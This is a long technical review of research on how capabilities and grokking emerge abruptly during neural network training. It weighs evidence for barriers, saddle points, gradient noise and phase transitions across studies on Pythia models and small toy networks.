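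In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues used saved copies of Pythia language models to look for the moment a capability appeared. Scores taken at the end of training cannot show this. The models came from ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) had trained nine of the ten at each size for *PolyPythias*.

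In one test, the model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. Baherwani and colleagues counted the capability as present once the model gave the right token the highest probability. Some of the smaller models never reached this point. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size succeeded, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. With only ten runs at each size, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%.

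Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two consecutive saved copies of the model. Copies were saved every 1,000 steps for most of the 143,000-step run. The probability is a continuous measure, so the jump did not come from scoring answers as pass or fail. Three other tests gave similar results: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

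Each test used a single prompt, because Baherwani and colleagues found that different prompts for the same task succeed at different steps.

Averages over many questions can hide differences between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy on multiple-choice tests varied little between random seeds, except in two of the 410-million-parameter runs, whose loss had spiked during training. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

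### Patching attention heads

Baherwani and colleagues attribute the jumps to the learning of sparse attention patterns, in which a head gives most of its weight to a few relevant tokens. In the repetition test, for example, one head learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy. Before the jump, both heads had spread their attention almost evenly.

To test whether these patterns cause the jump, the team ran the same prompt through the last copy of the model saved before the jump and the first saved after it. In the earlier copy, they replaced one head's attention weights with those from the later copy and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. They repeated this for every head. Replacing the attention weights of the 16 most influential heads together recovered most of the later copy's performance, and replacing fewer recovered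 less.

The rest of the earlier network could therefore already use the right attention patterns. But the team chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, and the later copy was usually only 1,000 steps ahead. The experiment shows what was missing just before the jump, but it doesn't explain why one run acquired it tens of thousands of steps before another.

The team also trained small networks on an artificial problem with a known solution. Each network received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each showing whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. The network learned the output bits abruptly, one at a time, and the order and timing changed with the random seed. When the team biased the attention towards the right input bits throughout training, the network learned the task almost at once. On a harder version, with eight input bits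 for each output, networks made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this bias and finished in under 1,000 with it.

Patching and the attention bias both resemble adding a seed crystal, because a small piece of the new state brings out the rest, but a seed crystal grows on its own once it is in the liquid. Patching changes only one calculation, and the network returns to its earlier behaviour when the patch is removed. The attention bias stays on throughout training and supplies the whole pattern, so the network does not need to keep or extend a fragment.

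A closer test would be to copy the trained weights of one, two, four or more heads into a network from earlier in training and resume training. If there is a critical size, training should erase groups of heads below that size and complete larger ones. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Baherwani and colleagues tried this.

### What two clusters do not prove

Scores can form two clusters without random waiting. Suppose the starting weights alone determine the step at which each network will jump, and these steps happen to be distributed like random waiting times. The share of networks that succeed within *T* steps is still 1 − exp(−λ*T*), and the scores form the same two clusters. A network fails if its starting weights put its jump after step *T*.

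Runs can form two clusters, those that have improved and those that have not, even without a barrier. This happens whenever the improvement is fast compared with the spread in its timing. If each network takes 1,000 steps to improve and the starting point varies evenly over 100,000 steps, only about 1% of runs are partway through at any moment.

The two studies cannot distinguish these explanations because changing the random seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data. In the Pythia runs, it also changed how documents were packed into training sequences.

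### Waiting times

If each run jumps after a single random step that occurs at a constant rate, the waiting times should be exponentially distributed, and about 10% of runs should jump within the first tenth of the average wait. If these early jumps are missing, a single step at a constant rate cannot explain the differences between runs.

Baherwani and colleagues estimated when each run jumped but did not fit a distribution to the times. Ten runs per size would be too few for a clear answer. If the waits were exponential, there would still be a 37% chance that none of ten runs jumped in the first tenth of the average wait. With 200 runs, as in the addition experiment, that chance would be about two in a billion, but Zhao and colleagues reported only scores at the end of training.

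The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters, fell during training in both studies. This complicates this test, because λ would probably not stay constant even if the jumps were random. *The Kinetics of Training* reports that waiting times in a toy network look exponentially distributed when the barrier is high and nearly fixed when it is low.

Some changes in the Pythia models happen too regularly to fit exponentially distributed waiting times, whose standard deviation equals their mean. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to divide each run into stages. In the 160-million-parameter models, the second stage change came at about step 18,000, give or take 800 steps. These stages describe the network as a whole, and all the runs shared a learning-rate schedule, so individual capabilities could still appear at random times within them.

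### Repeating a run from the same starting point

An exponential distribution of waiting times before a capability appears would not by itself show that chance during training makes the runs diverge, because fixed differences between starting weights could produce the same distribution. A more direct test is to repeat the run with the same starting weights but a different data order, much like refreezing the same drop.

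Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks to tell whether the number of ones in a few hidden positions of a random bit string was odd or even. In a million runs, some networks took much longer than usual to learn this, but none learned it much earlier. If they had been searching at random, with the same chance of success at each step, they would have succeeded most often at the very start.

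Barak and colleagues then repeated runs from the same starting weights with new data. The timing varied little between these repeats and much more between runs with different starting weights. This is strong evidence against random waiting for this problem, and it resembles Vali's finding that drops froze in nearly the same order each time. The repeats used 128 examples per training step. Smaller batches would make each step noisier and might make the timing more random.

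Data order had more influence in another experiment. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to judge whether brackets were properly nested. Counting the brackets of each kind also gave the right answer on every training example. On new examples where the two rules disagreed, the networks' scores peaked near 0% and 90%.

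The team varied the starting weights and the data order separately and found that they had similar effects. Changing either alone could move the final score by more than 90 percentage points. Li and colleagues measured which rule a network ended up with, while Barak and colleagues measured how long it took to find the only solution, so the results do not contradict each other. They show that neither source of randomness can be ruled out in advance for a language model.

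Researchers can also restart training from copies of the network saved before the jump. If the jump occurs at a constant rate, earlier training should not affect the remaining time, so copies from step 10,000 and step 50,000 should take equally long on average to jump. If the network has been making hidden progress, the later copies should jump sooner, and their remaining times should vary less.

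Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, used this kind of branching for a different purpose. They continued training copies of one partly trained model with the data in different orders, then measured how much the resulting models disagreed. Models that branched later differed less in their predictions, so longer shared training fixes more of a model's behaviour. However, the team measured disagreement over text in general and did not record when any capability appeared.

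Some of the models needed for the direct test on Pythia already exist. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) studied how preferences pass from one model to another, using three public models with 160 million parameters that have the same starting weights but were trained on the data in different orders. If saved copies from throughout these runs are available, the method of Baherwani and colleagues could show whether a capability appears at nearly the same step in all three. Three runs are too few to establish the shape of a waiting-time distribution, but widely different times would show that the starting weights alone do not determine when the capability appears.

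## Network models with two competing states

A barrier can delay a change in a network only if the network has two states it could settle in. Nobody can yet calculate whether a large language model has two such states for any of its capabilities. Physicists have done the calculation for networks of one or two layers that learn artificial tasks.

### From trained weights to a free energy

These calculations usually assume a training method with added noise. At each step the training program moves the weights a little way down the slope of the loss, shrinks them slightly, and adds a small random change. The shrinking, known as weight decay, keeps the weights from growing large. After enough steps, the chance of finding the network with weights θ is proportional to

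exp(−[*L*(θ) + (γ/2)|θ|²]/*T*),

where *L* is the loss on the training data, γ the strength of the weight decay, |θ|² the sum of the squared weights and *T* the strength of the noise. Molecules at a fixed temperature follow the same formula, with their energy in place of the expression in square brackets.

Many settings of the weights make a network behave in the same way. The probability that an order parameter has the value *m* is the sum of the probabilities of all the settings with that value. The negative logarithm of this probability is an effective free energy *F*(*m*). A behaviour with a thousand times as many settings as another is equally probable if its penalised loss is 6.9*T* higher.

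In a large system, *F*(*m*) is approximately Λ*s*(*m*), where Λ grows with the size of the system but the shape of the curve *s* does not depend on it. If *s* has two valleys whose depths differ by Δ*s*, the deeper one is exp(ΛΔ*s*) times as probable. In the copying experiment of Lavie and colleagues, Λ was 750, so a difference of only 0.01 makes one state about 1,800 times as probable as the other. Adding training data changes the shape of *s*. When a second valley becomes the deeper one, nearly all the probability moves to it and the order parameter jumps, which is a first-order transition.

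### Neurons that learn a cubic rule

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, used this method to study grokking, in which a network suddenly improves on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. They examined which state a network ends up in after very long training, and how that state changes with the amount of data, the noise or the width of the network. They did not calculate when the improvement happens during a run.

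In their main example each input is a list of 150 random numbers. A fixed rule, the "teacher", multiplies each number by its own weight and adds up the results to give *z*. The correct answer is

*y* = *z* + ε(*z*³ − 3*z*), with ε = −0.3.

The network has 700 neurons and is trained on 3,000 examples. Each neuron applies an S-shaped function to its own weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the results.

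The order parameter is the overlap between one neuron's weights and the teacher's, found by multiplying the two lists of weights item by item and adding up. It is near 0 for a neuron that has picked up nothing about the teacher and near 1 or −1 for one that has specialised. The control parameter combines several settings:

*u* = *n*²σₐ²/(σ⁴*dN*),

where *n* is the number of examples, *d* the length of the input, *N* the number of neurons, σ² the noise, and σₐ² the typical squared size that weight decay allows the output weights. More data or less noise raises *u*.

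When *u* is below about 30.2, the free energy is lowest at zero overlap. In this state the network can learn part of the linear term *z*, because small shifts spread over many neurons are enough, but it learns almost none of the cubic term. At this critical value of *u*, the minima near overlaps of 1 and −1 become as deep as the one at zero.

With the settings above, *u* reaches 30.2 when σ² is 0.18. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks to check this and saw the cubic term first appear at about that noise level, more sharply in larger versions of the system. They list only five noise levels, spaced 0.05 apart, so the experiment places the onset between 0.15 and 0.20. In a more demanding check, they pooled the neurons of all 200 networks and counted how often each overlap occurred, which measures the free-energy curve directly. The counts agreed well with the calculated curve, and in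 larger systems the agreement extended to rarer overlaps.

The transition also lets the networks learn from less data. An infinitely wide network of this kind would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic term. The 700-neuron networks began to learn it with 3,000, because neurons that have aligned with the teacher's direction while learning the easy linear term can use the same direction for the cubic one.

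### Why only some neurons specialise

Past the critical point, some neurons specialise, while the overlap of the rest stays near zero. Rubin and colleagues compare this with vapour in a slowly shrinking container. The pressure rises until droplets form, but each droplet removes vapour and relieves the pressure, so only part of the vapour condenses. In the network, the remaining error acts as the pressure. They call the specialised neurons droplets, although these neurons have no position in space and no surface.

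Their second example, modular addition, gives a simple formula for this feedback. Modular addition works like a clock: with a modulus of 401, 400 + 3 gives 2. The weights of each neuron can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. If *m* is the strength of one frequency in a neuron, its free energy is proportional to

*m*² − *ua*²*m*⁴ + (*g*/3)*m*⁶.

Here *u* again rises as the noise falls, *g* is the strength of an extra penalty on large weights, and *a* measures how much of the answer the network still gets wrong. The curve has the same three powers as the one used earlier to explain first-order transitions. Raising *u* lowers the second valley, but as soon as some neurons move into it, *a* shrinks, which raises the valley again. The two valleys therefore stay at almost the same height while the noise σ² falls from 0.227 to 0.175 and *a* drops from about 1 to 0.7. Below 0.175,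 nearly every neuron has left the valley at zero.

Rubin and colleagues found these values by solving the equations numerically rather than by training networks. They chose the *m*⁶ penalty partly for convenience, though they report similar behaviour with a more natural one. The calculation uses every possible sum as training data, so there are no unseen examples on which a network could improve late in training.

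To connect the theory with grokking in the usual sense, they trained more networks on the cubic rule with only 600 examples and tested them on new ones. This time they crossed the transition by reducing the number of neurons from 2,800 to 700. In the networks with 700 neurons, the loss on new examples stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time, then dropped sharply. Only the narrower networks learned the cubic term, the reverse of what people report for language models.

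### A layer that learns to copy

In the repetition test on the Pythia models, one attention head learned to attend to the previous token just as the capability appeared. The single-layer network of Lavie and colleagues is a simplified model of that step. It has one head and receives 25 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of five. At each position, it must output the previous token.

Two order parameters describe the head's behavior. One measures how strongly it attends to all positions equally, which provides only token frequencies. The other measures how strongly it attends to the previous position, which solves the task.

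Standard attention uses the softmax function, which turns a head's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. More attention to the previous token therefore means less to the other positions, so the two order parameters reduce to one. The free energy, as a function of this parameter, has one minimum where attention is nearly even and another where the head copies. The jump near 300 training sequences occurs where the second minimum becomes deeper than the first.

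Linear attention uses the scores directly, so the head can also ignore the text altogether, and it does so with very little data. The continuous transition happens with more data, when even attention starts to grow from zero. Lavie and colleagues calculate that this happens at about 23 sequences, but they put it at about 100 when describing the trained networks. Copying takes over gradually from about 320 sequences onwards. They class this last change as a crossover because of a symmetry in the free energy, which stays the same when both order parameters change sign. This symmetry is already broken when even attention appears with one sign or the other, so copying can then grow smoothly.

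The calculation assumes noisy training that lasts long enough to visit both valleys. To test whether it applies to ordinary training, the team trained ten networks at each amount of data with Adam, a standard training algorithm, without the added noise. With linear attention, some runs ended in a poorer valley, and the team left these out of the comparison. With softmax attention, every run reached the lowest valley, and the order parameter jumped where the theory predicted. The theory also correctly predicted how the threshold moved when the team changed the sequence length or vocabulary size.

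This is strong evidence for two competing states, but it is also evidence against a long wait between them. The point where the valleys are equally deep corresponds to a supersaturation of 1, where the barrier keeps water vapour from condensing. If the softmax networks had faced a comparable barrier, some of those with slightly more than 300 sequences should have stayed with even attention, but none did. Training moves through the full space of weights, and Lavie and colleagues note that its path does not follow the slope of the free energy. Training may go around the barrier between the valleys or cross it easily. The runs that did get stuck used linear attention, for which the theory predicts no first-order transition.

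Hysteresis would be further evidence of a barrier. Lavie and colleagues trained separate networks at each amount of data, so their results cannot show it. One test would be to take a network that copies, cut its data to fewer than 300 sequences and continue training. If the two valleys are real and the barrier matters, the network should keep copying for a while.

### Whether a jump gives any warning

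Because a first-order jump comes without warning, Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying with softmax attention is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities", which may limit how well developers can monitor new capabilities.

The conclusion applies when someone trains networks on increasing amounts of data and watches the order parameter. It does not cover warnings during a single training run, because the theory does not describe what happens within one. It also does not rule out predicting the threshold by other means, since the paper's formula gives it from the sequence length, the vocabulary size and the training settings.

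Rubin and colleagues are more hopeful about finding warning signs, although their transition is also first-order. Before the transition, a few neurons already have overlaps typical of the new state, and these outliers become more common as it approaches. Rubin and colleagues suggest watching for them as a sign that a network is close to grokking. Similarly, small clusters in a vapour become more common as the supersaturation rises, long before any of them grows. The method needs many neurons that can change separately, so it would not work on Lavie and colleagues' network, which has only one head. It would also be hard to use in a very large system, where the outliers are so rare before the transition that an observer might never see one.

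### Late improvement without a barrier

Grokking does not require two minima. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) presents models simple enough that the whole course of training can be solved exactly.

Their simplest model sorts points on a line into two classes. The positive points all lie to the right of ε and the negative points to the left of −ε, with a gap between them. The model is a single number *b*, and it calls a point positive if it lies to the right of *b*. Without extra penalties on the size of *b*, training moves it smoothly towards a final value *b*∞:

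*b*(*t*) = *b*∞ + (*b*₀ − *b*∞)e⁻ᵗ.

Suppose *b* starts at 1 and moves toward 0, ε is 0.1, and the positive training point nearest the gap is at 0.3. The model stops making training errors when *b* passes 0.3, at *t* = 1.2. Žunkovič and Ilievski assume that points become exponentially rarer with distance from the gap, so at that point the model still misclassifies about 9% of new points, those between 0.1 and 0.3. The error on new points reaches zero only when *b* enters the gap, at *t* = 2.3.

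Just before that moment, the error is proportional to the time left. Žunkovič and Ilievski describe this as a second-order, or continuous, transition with a critical exponent of 1. For points spread evenly through two balls in *D* dimensions, the exponent is (*D* + 1)/2. In nine dimensions the exponent is 5, so halving the time left divides the error by 32.

The transition in these models is the moment when the last errors disappear. This is a smaller change than the jump from guessing to near-perfect scores that made grokking well known. But it shows that a network can improve on new examples well after it has fitted the training examples, while its parameters move steadily down a loss with a single minimum. Žunkovič and Ilievski also calculated how the delay varies between runs. The variation comes entirely from the training examples and the starting weights, because training itself is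 deterministic.

In one experiment, they trained a larger model to predict a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. When they supplied features that identified the neighbours exactly, the error dropped by 1/4 in a single jump. This happened because the two neighbours have four possible colour combinations, and the model started to get all the cells with one combination right at the same moment. With less exact features, the error fell continuously.

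Žunkovič and Ilievski call the jump first-order. However, they trained only the last, linear part of this model, and the squared-error loss they used has no separate minima when the trained part is linear. The jump occurs because the data contain only a few distinct cases. A sudden fall in the error rate is therefore not enough to show that a network has two competing states, even if the error rate is the quantity of interest.

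### Does the change sharpen as the system grows?

Nobody can calculate the free energy in experiments on real networks, and any finite system gives a smooth curve. Physicists deal with this by repeating the experiment at several system sizes. If there is a true transition, the curve should become steeper as the system grows, and the location of the change should settle at a definite point. In a crossover, the curve stays rounded however large the system is.

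Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied these tests to a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, as it learned modular addition. They kept the network fixed and used the modulus *p* as the system size, with 13 primes from 53 to 251. The control parameter was the fraction *f* of the *p*² possible sums used for training. They trained 50 networks with different random seeds for each combination of *p* and *f*.

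The order parameter measures how the network represents sums it has not trained on. It is the logarithm of a ratio: the variance of the last hidden layer's activity in the five directions where it varies most, divided by the variance in all other directions. The value rises when the network replaces scattered, memorised responses with a few organised patterns.

They then calculated a ratio based on one that the physicist Kurt Binder introduced for magnets:

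*U* = 1 − ⟨*m*⁴⟩/(3⟨*m*²⟩²),

where the brackets are averages over the 50 networks. At a true transition, the curves of *U* against *f* for different sizes should cross at the same point. They crossed near *f* = 0.39. A second round with six primes up to 397 and more closely spaced fractions gave 0.418, and the spread of the crossings shrank from 0.057 to 0.019. Bi and colleagues counted only the main group of crossings, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it would otherwise.

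Another test uses the variation between the 50 networks, which peaks near the transition. In a true transition the peak keeps growing with size, while in a crossover it levels off. Bi and colleagues fitted both patterns and compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a formula fits and penalizes each adjustable constant. The growing curve scored better by 11.4 in the first round and 16.8 in the second, and a difference of 10 usually counts as strong evidence.

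The result depends on the curve Bi and colleagues chose to represent a crossover, which was proportional to 1 − e^(−*bp*). This curve is steepest at the start and then flattens, so it fits badly whenever the peak grows faster and faster over the sizes tested. A crossover whose peak first rises steeply and levels off only beyond *p* = 397 would also have fit better than this curve. Bi and colleagues say they tested against a simple alternative, not every possible crossover.

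The length of training may also have influenced the boundary. Each run lasted up to 40,000 steps of 512 examples. At *f* = 0.4, a full run shows each training sum about 18,000 times when *p* is 53, but only about 325 times when *p* is 397. Some networks that had not reorganised by the end might have done so later, as vapour that stays clear for a second may condense within a day.

The tests do not show whether the transition is first-order or continuous. In the first round, the lowest values of *U* extrapolated to about zero for very large *p*, which suggests a continuous transition. In the second round, they became negative for the two largest primes and extrapolated to −0.67, which could happen if the networks had split into two groups. But the values of *m* for individual networks still formed a single cluster.

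A small second group could be hard to detect. If a fraction *q* of the networks had the same large value of *m* and the rest had a value near zero, *U* would be 1 − 1/(3*q*), which is −0.67 when *q* is one fifth, or only ten networks out of 50. Bi and colleagues used two methods to look for separate groups. One requires the groups to be of similar size, so it could miss a minority like this. The other, a smoothed histogram, also found only one peak. Testing several hundred networks at one setting near the boundary would show much more clearly whether a second group exists.

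### A measure that changes gradually during training

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, looked for a transition in the gradients, the numbers the training program uses to decide how to change each parameter. He linked a network's parameters in an artificial graph. Whenever a gradient was among the largest tenth, part of it spread to its neighbours, which could push them over the threshold too and start a cascade. The method is a standard earthquake model with gradients in place of stress.

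In networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, Wang found that the largest cascade grew roughly as *N*ᴰ, where *N* is the number of parameters. The exponent *D*, which he calls an effective dimension, rose continuously from about 0.90 before the networks learned their task to 1.20 afterwards. The largest cascade therefore grew about 18-fold from the smallest network to the largest before learning, and 47-fold after it. With random gradients, *D* stayed at about 1 throughout. Wang concludes that training by itself carries the network through a critical point, as adding grains does in a sandpile.

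The gradual rise in *D* is weak evidence against a jump. Calculating *D* at any step requires combining networks of all eight sizes, which learned at different times, between 12 and 134 passes through the data. In that period some networks had changed and others had not, so *D* would rise gradually even if each network changed suddenly. When Wang divided each run at its own moment of learning, he obtained two clearly separate values.

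The task also had only four examples, used for both training and testing, so there were no unseen examples on which the networks could improve. Wang reports that a companion study found the same pattern in a transformer trained on modular addition and tested on separate examples.

### Data, noise and model size

The debate about language models started with graphs in which a score rises as models get larger. None of these studies reproduces those graphs. The table lists what each study changed to cause the transition and what, if anything, it enlarged to make the transition sharper.

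| Study | Changed to cause the transition | Enlarged to sharpen it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | Noise, or number of neurons | Input length, neurons and examples together |
| Lavie and colleagues | Number of training sequences | Sequence length, in the theory |
| Žunkovič and Ilievski | Training time | Nothing |
| Bi and colleagues | Fraction of sums used for training | Modulus |
| Wang | Training time | Number of parameters |

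Bi and colleagues chose not to use the number of parameters as the system size. Finite-size tests require a series of systems that differ only in size, and the team argues that a wider or deeper network is a different kind of model.

Only Rubin and colleagues crossed a transition by changing the size of the network, and they had to shrink it. Their formula suggests how this result could be consistent with larger language models gaining capabilities. If the other settings stay fixed, *u* is proportional to *n*²/*N*, so adding neurons alone lowers it. But developers usually train larger models on more data. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of neurons, *u* rises in proportion to both, and the larger network moves towards the transition. The extra data would then cause the change, but a graph of capability against model size alone would not show this. Nobody has tested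 this formula on a language model.

The models share some important features with real training. Softmax attention and Adam are standard in language models, and copying the previous token is part of a circuit that language models learn. The main difference is that each network learns one task from artificial data, while a language model learns many tasks from text in which some patterns are common and others very rare. Lavie and colleagues also omit the second layer, which would use the copied token to continue a repeated passage, and they say that adding it might change the type of transition.

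The free-energy calculations also do not give the number of training steps a network needs to reach the favoured state, because that depends on how training moves the network over or around the barrier.

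## What carries a network off a plateau

A network's loss often stays flat for thousands of steps and then drops quickly. The network may be stuck behind a barrier until random disturbances push it over. The loss can also stay flat because a new pattern is growing from a tiny start, because the network is making progress that doesn't show up in the loss, or because very few changes to the weights would lower the loss. Only the first of these causes resembles nucleation. The causes can overlap, but changing the noise or repeating the run should give different results depending on which are present.

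### Noise that pushes a network over a barrier

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) studied networks simple enough for them to calculate the barrier. Each network has three layers and 170 weights. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so the whole network acts as a single matrix. The task has two features, or independent links between input and output, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. A network can learn both features, only the stronger one, or neither.

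A penalty on large weights creates the barrier. Suppose each layer carries a feature with weight *x*, so the network as a whole reproduces it with strength *x*³. If *s* is the feature's true strength and β the size of the penalty, learning the feature changes the loss by

−*sx*³ + (3β/2)*x*² + *x*⁶/2.

When *x* is small, the last term hardly matters, so the gain grows with the cube of *x* and the cost with the square, as in a droplet. A feature with *x* below about β/*s* shrinks, and a larger one grows. But the cube comes from the number of layers rather than a volume, and the network has no surface. In a network with two layers, gain and cost both grow with the square, so there is no critical size or barrier.

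To trap a network, Ersoy and Wiesner first trained it with a penalty just large enough to remove the weaker feature, then lowered the penalty, β, to 0.32. The network kept only one feature for about 5,500 epochs (passes through the training data), then abruptly learned the other. Networks that started from random weights learned both in about 10 epochs, and one that started with neither feature took more than 10,000, so the learning time depended on the network's starting state, an effect called hysteresis.

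They also produced something close to grokking by using only 25 training examples and a much smaller penalty. The error on new examples stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs, then fell sharply. A linear network can't memorise examples of this kind, so the training error never reached zero, whereas in ordinary grokking it nearly does.

The noise comes from the training method, stochastic gradient descent. It calculates each step from a small random batch of examples, so the step differs from the one that the full data would give. If this noise acts like heat, its temperature *T* is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The average wait should then be

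τ = *A* exp(Δ*E*/*T*),

where Δ*E* is the height of the barrier and *A* depends on the shape of the loss around it. Formulas of this kind bear the name of the chemist Svante Arrhenius. They predict that ln τ rises in a straight line with batch size divided by learning rate. Ersoy and Wiesner tested this with five learning rates, a batch size of 64 and 50 random seeds per setting. The fit gave *R*² = 0.991, where 1 is a perfect line. *The Kinetics of Training* applies a temperature test to six training settings.

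The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Without any barrier, the wait might be inversely proportional to the learning rate, and a straight line fitted to such waits at the same five rates would still have an *R*² of 0.91. Varying the batch size would be a better test, because it changes the noise without changing the average speed of training. Checking the distribution of the 50 waits at each setting would also be a better test, because it should be exponential if networks cross a single barrier at random.

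The slope of the line gives a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, but Ersoy and Wiesner put the barrier along the lowest path out of the trapped state at 0.003. They attribute the difference to the other 169 dimensions. They argue that in most of these, the trapped state is a narrow valley and the pass out of it is wide, which raises the effective barrier.

The widths of the valley and the pass can't explain the line's steepness, because they affect *A*, which multiplies every wait by the same factor and so moves the line up or down without making it steeper. A wide pass also shortens the wait. The conversion from noise to temperature is a likelier source of error. Ersoy and Wiesner based it on the gradient noise summed over all directions, although only noise along the escape path helps a network cross the pass. If their temperature is too high by some factor, the fitted barrier is too high by the same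 factor.

It is also unclear which state is the stable one. The loss formula above gives the two states equal loss at β = (*s*/2)^(4/3), which is 0.295 for the weaker feature. At 0.32, the loss is 0.02 higher in the state with both features than in the trapped state, and the barrier to reaching it is 0.028 instead of 0.003. Heat would then tend to keep the network in the trapped state. Some runs may have used a smaller penalty than the text gives, since one caption gives β as 0.03. The experiments show long trapping followed by sudden escape, but they don't establish that the networks crossed the barrier in the formula.

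### Why gradient noise is not a temperature

Arrhenius-type formulas assume that noise is equally strong everywhere and in every direction. *Kramers' law* (2011), a review of the theory, describes the standard case, in which a small particle in a liquid moves between valleys as random collisions push it around. Gradient noise, by contrast, varies in strength with both position and direction.

In *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021), Mori, Ziyin and colleagues calculated the noise in SGD near a minimum of the loss. The noise is strong in directions where the loss curves steeply and almost absent in flat ones. It is also proportional to the loss itself, so it disappears when the network fits every training example. They confirmed this proportionality late in training for two image classifiers.

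With this kind of noise, the escape rate depends on the ratio of the loss at the pass to the loss in the valley, and not on the difference:

rate ∝ (*L*ₚₐₛₛ/*L*ᵥₐₗₗₑᵧ)^−(*B*/(η*h*) + 1 − *n*/2).

Here *B* is the batch size, η the learning rate, *h* the curvature of the valley along the escape path, and *n* the number of steep directions. Suppose the exponent is −100 and the loss at the pass is 0.003 higher than in the valley. If the loss in the valley is 1, the barrier slows escape by a factor of only 1.35. If the loss in the valley is 0.01, the factor is about 2.5 × 10¹¹. At an ordinary temperature, the barrier would slow escape by the same factor in both cases.

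Mori and colleagues checked the formula on a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They measured how long the loss took to rise past various thresholds, and the times followed the predicted power law. The network did not have to cross into another valley, so the experiment tested how far the noise can push a network uphill, not a complete escape.

In this formula, too, the logarithm of the wait is linear in batch size divided by learning rate, so Ersoy and Wiesner's straight line is consistent with both gradient noise and heat. An experiment could distinguish them by raising the loss in the valley without changing the height of the barrier, which would speed up escape only if the ratio matters. The dependence on loss also makes it harder to explain grokking by noise. Training loss is usually very low during the long wait, so the noise is weakest when escape would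 depend on it, unless weight decay keeps the loss from vanishing.

Gradient noise can even hold a network in place. In most designs, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, no training example produces a gradient that would change them. Close to that point, the noise is roughly proportional to the size of the weights. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, explain the effect with a single weight. If its average growth rate is μ and its relative noise is ζ, its logarithm changes at an average rate of

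μ − ζ²/2.

For example, suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance. Over a long run the weight almost certainly shrinks towards zero, even though the average factor is 1.05, because one step of each kind leaves it at 0.9 of its original size. Stronger noise of this kind can keep a network at a point even when the loss slopes downhill from there, whereas more heat would help it leave.

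Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, proved that stochastic gradient descent can jump from a state with more features to one with fewer but has no chance of jumping back. The result holds for linear networks with at least three layers, trained with a weight penalty to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, when the penalty and learning rate are small enough. In one run, a network lost its second feature after about 2,000 steps.

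The escapes that Ersoy and Wiesner report go in the opposite direction. Their task was different and their main experiments used a large penalty, so the theorem may not apply. If it does, lowering the learning rate far enough should stop the escapes, whereas an Arrhenius formula predicts only that they become rarer. Wang and Jacot conclude that treating gradient noise as heat is inadequate.

Flat directions are a problem for the factor *A* even if the noise is ordinary heat. In *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*, Berglund and Gentz (2008) point out that the usual formula gives a wait of zero or infinity if any of the curvatures it uses is zero, and they derive corrections for several such cases. Large networks have many nearly flat directions, so the height of the barrier is not enough to predict the number of steps.

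### Slow departure from a saddle point

A saddle point is a place where the loss is level but falls in at least one direction, as at the top of a mountain pass. A network near one can lower its loss immediately, but the slope is so slight that the loss barely changes at first.

Let *x* be its distance from the saddle along the downhill direction, and suppose *x* grows at a rate proportional to itself, d*x*/d*t* = *ax*. Starting from a small distance ε, it follows *x* = εe^(*at*) and reaches 1 at

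*t* = (1/*a*) ln(1/ε).

With *a* = 0.01 per step and ε = 0.001, this takes 691 steps. In a two-layer linear network, *x* is the weight in each layer and the feature's strength is *x*². After 461 steps the feature has only 1% of its final strength, so nearly all the visible improvement comes in the last third of the steps.

The wait varies little between runs because it depends on the logarithm of the starting distance, ε. Doubling that distance shortens the wait by 69 steps, or 10%. If the starting distances follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 8% of runs start within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero and wait at least 230 steps longer than a run that starts one standard deviation away. Hardly any start more than three standard deviations away, and even their wait is only about 110 steps shorter than that run's. Unlike random barrier crossing, this produces some late runs but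 no very early ones.

Changing the noise also helps show whether a saddle or a barrier is holding the network on the plateau. At a saddle, ordinary noise helps mainly by moving the network a little further from its starting point, so even a large change in the noise changes the wait only logarithmically. Without any noise, the network would still leave a saddle unless it started exactly on it, but it would never cross a barrier.

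A single training run can pass several saddles. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that a network starting from small weights learns its features in order of strength, and that a feature half as strong takes about twice as long to appear. The loss therefore falls in steps, and each flat stretch is much longer than the drop that follows.

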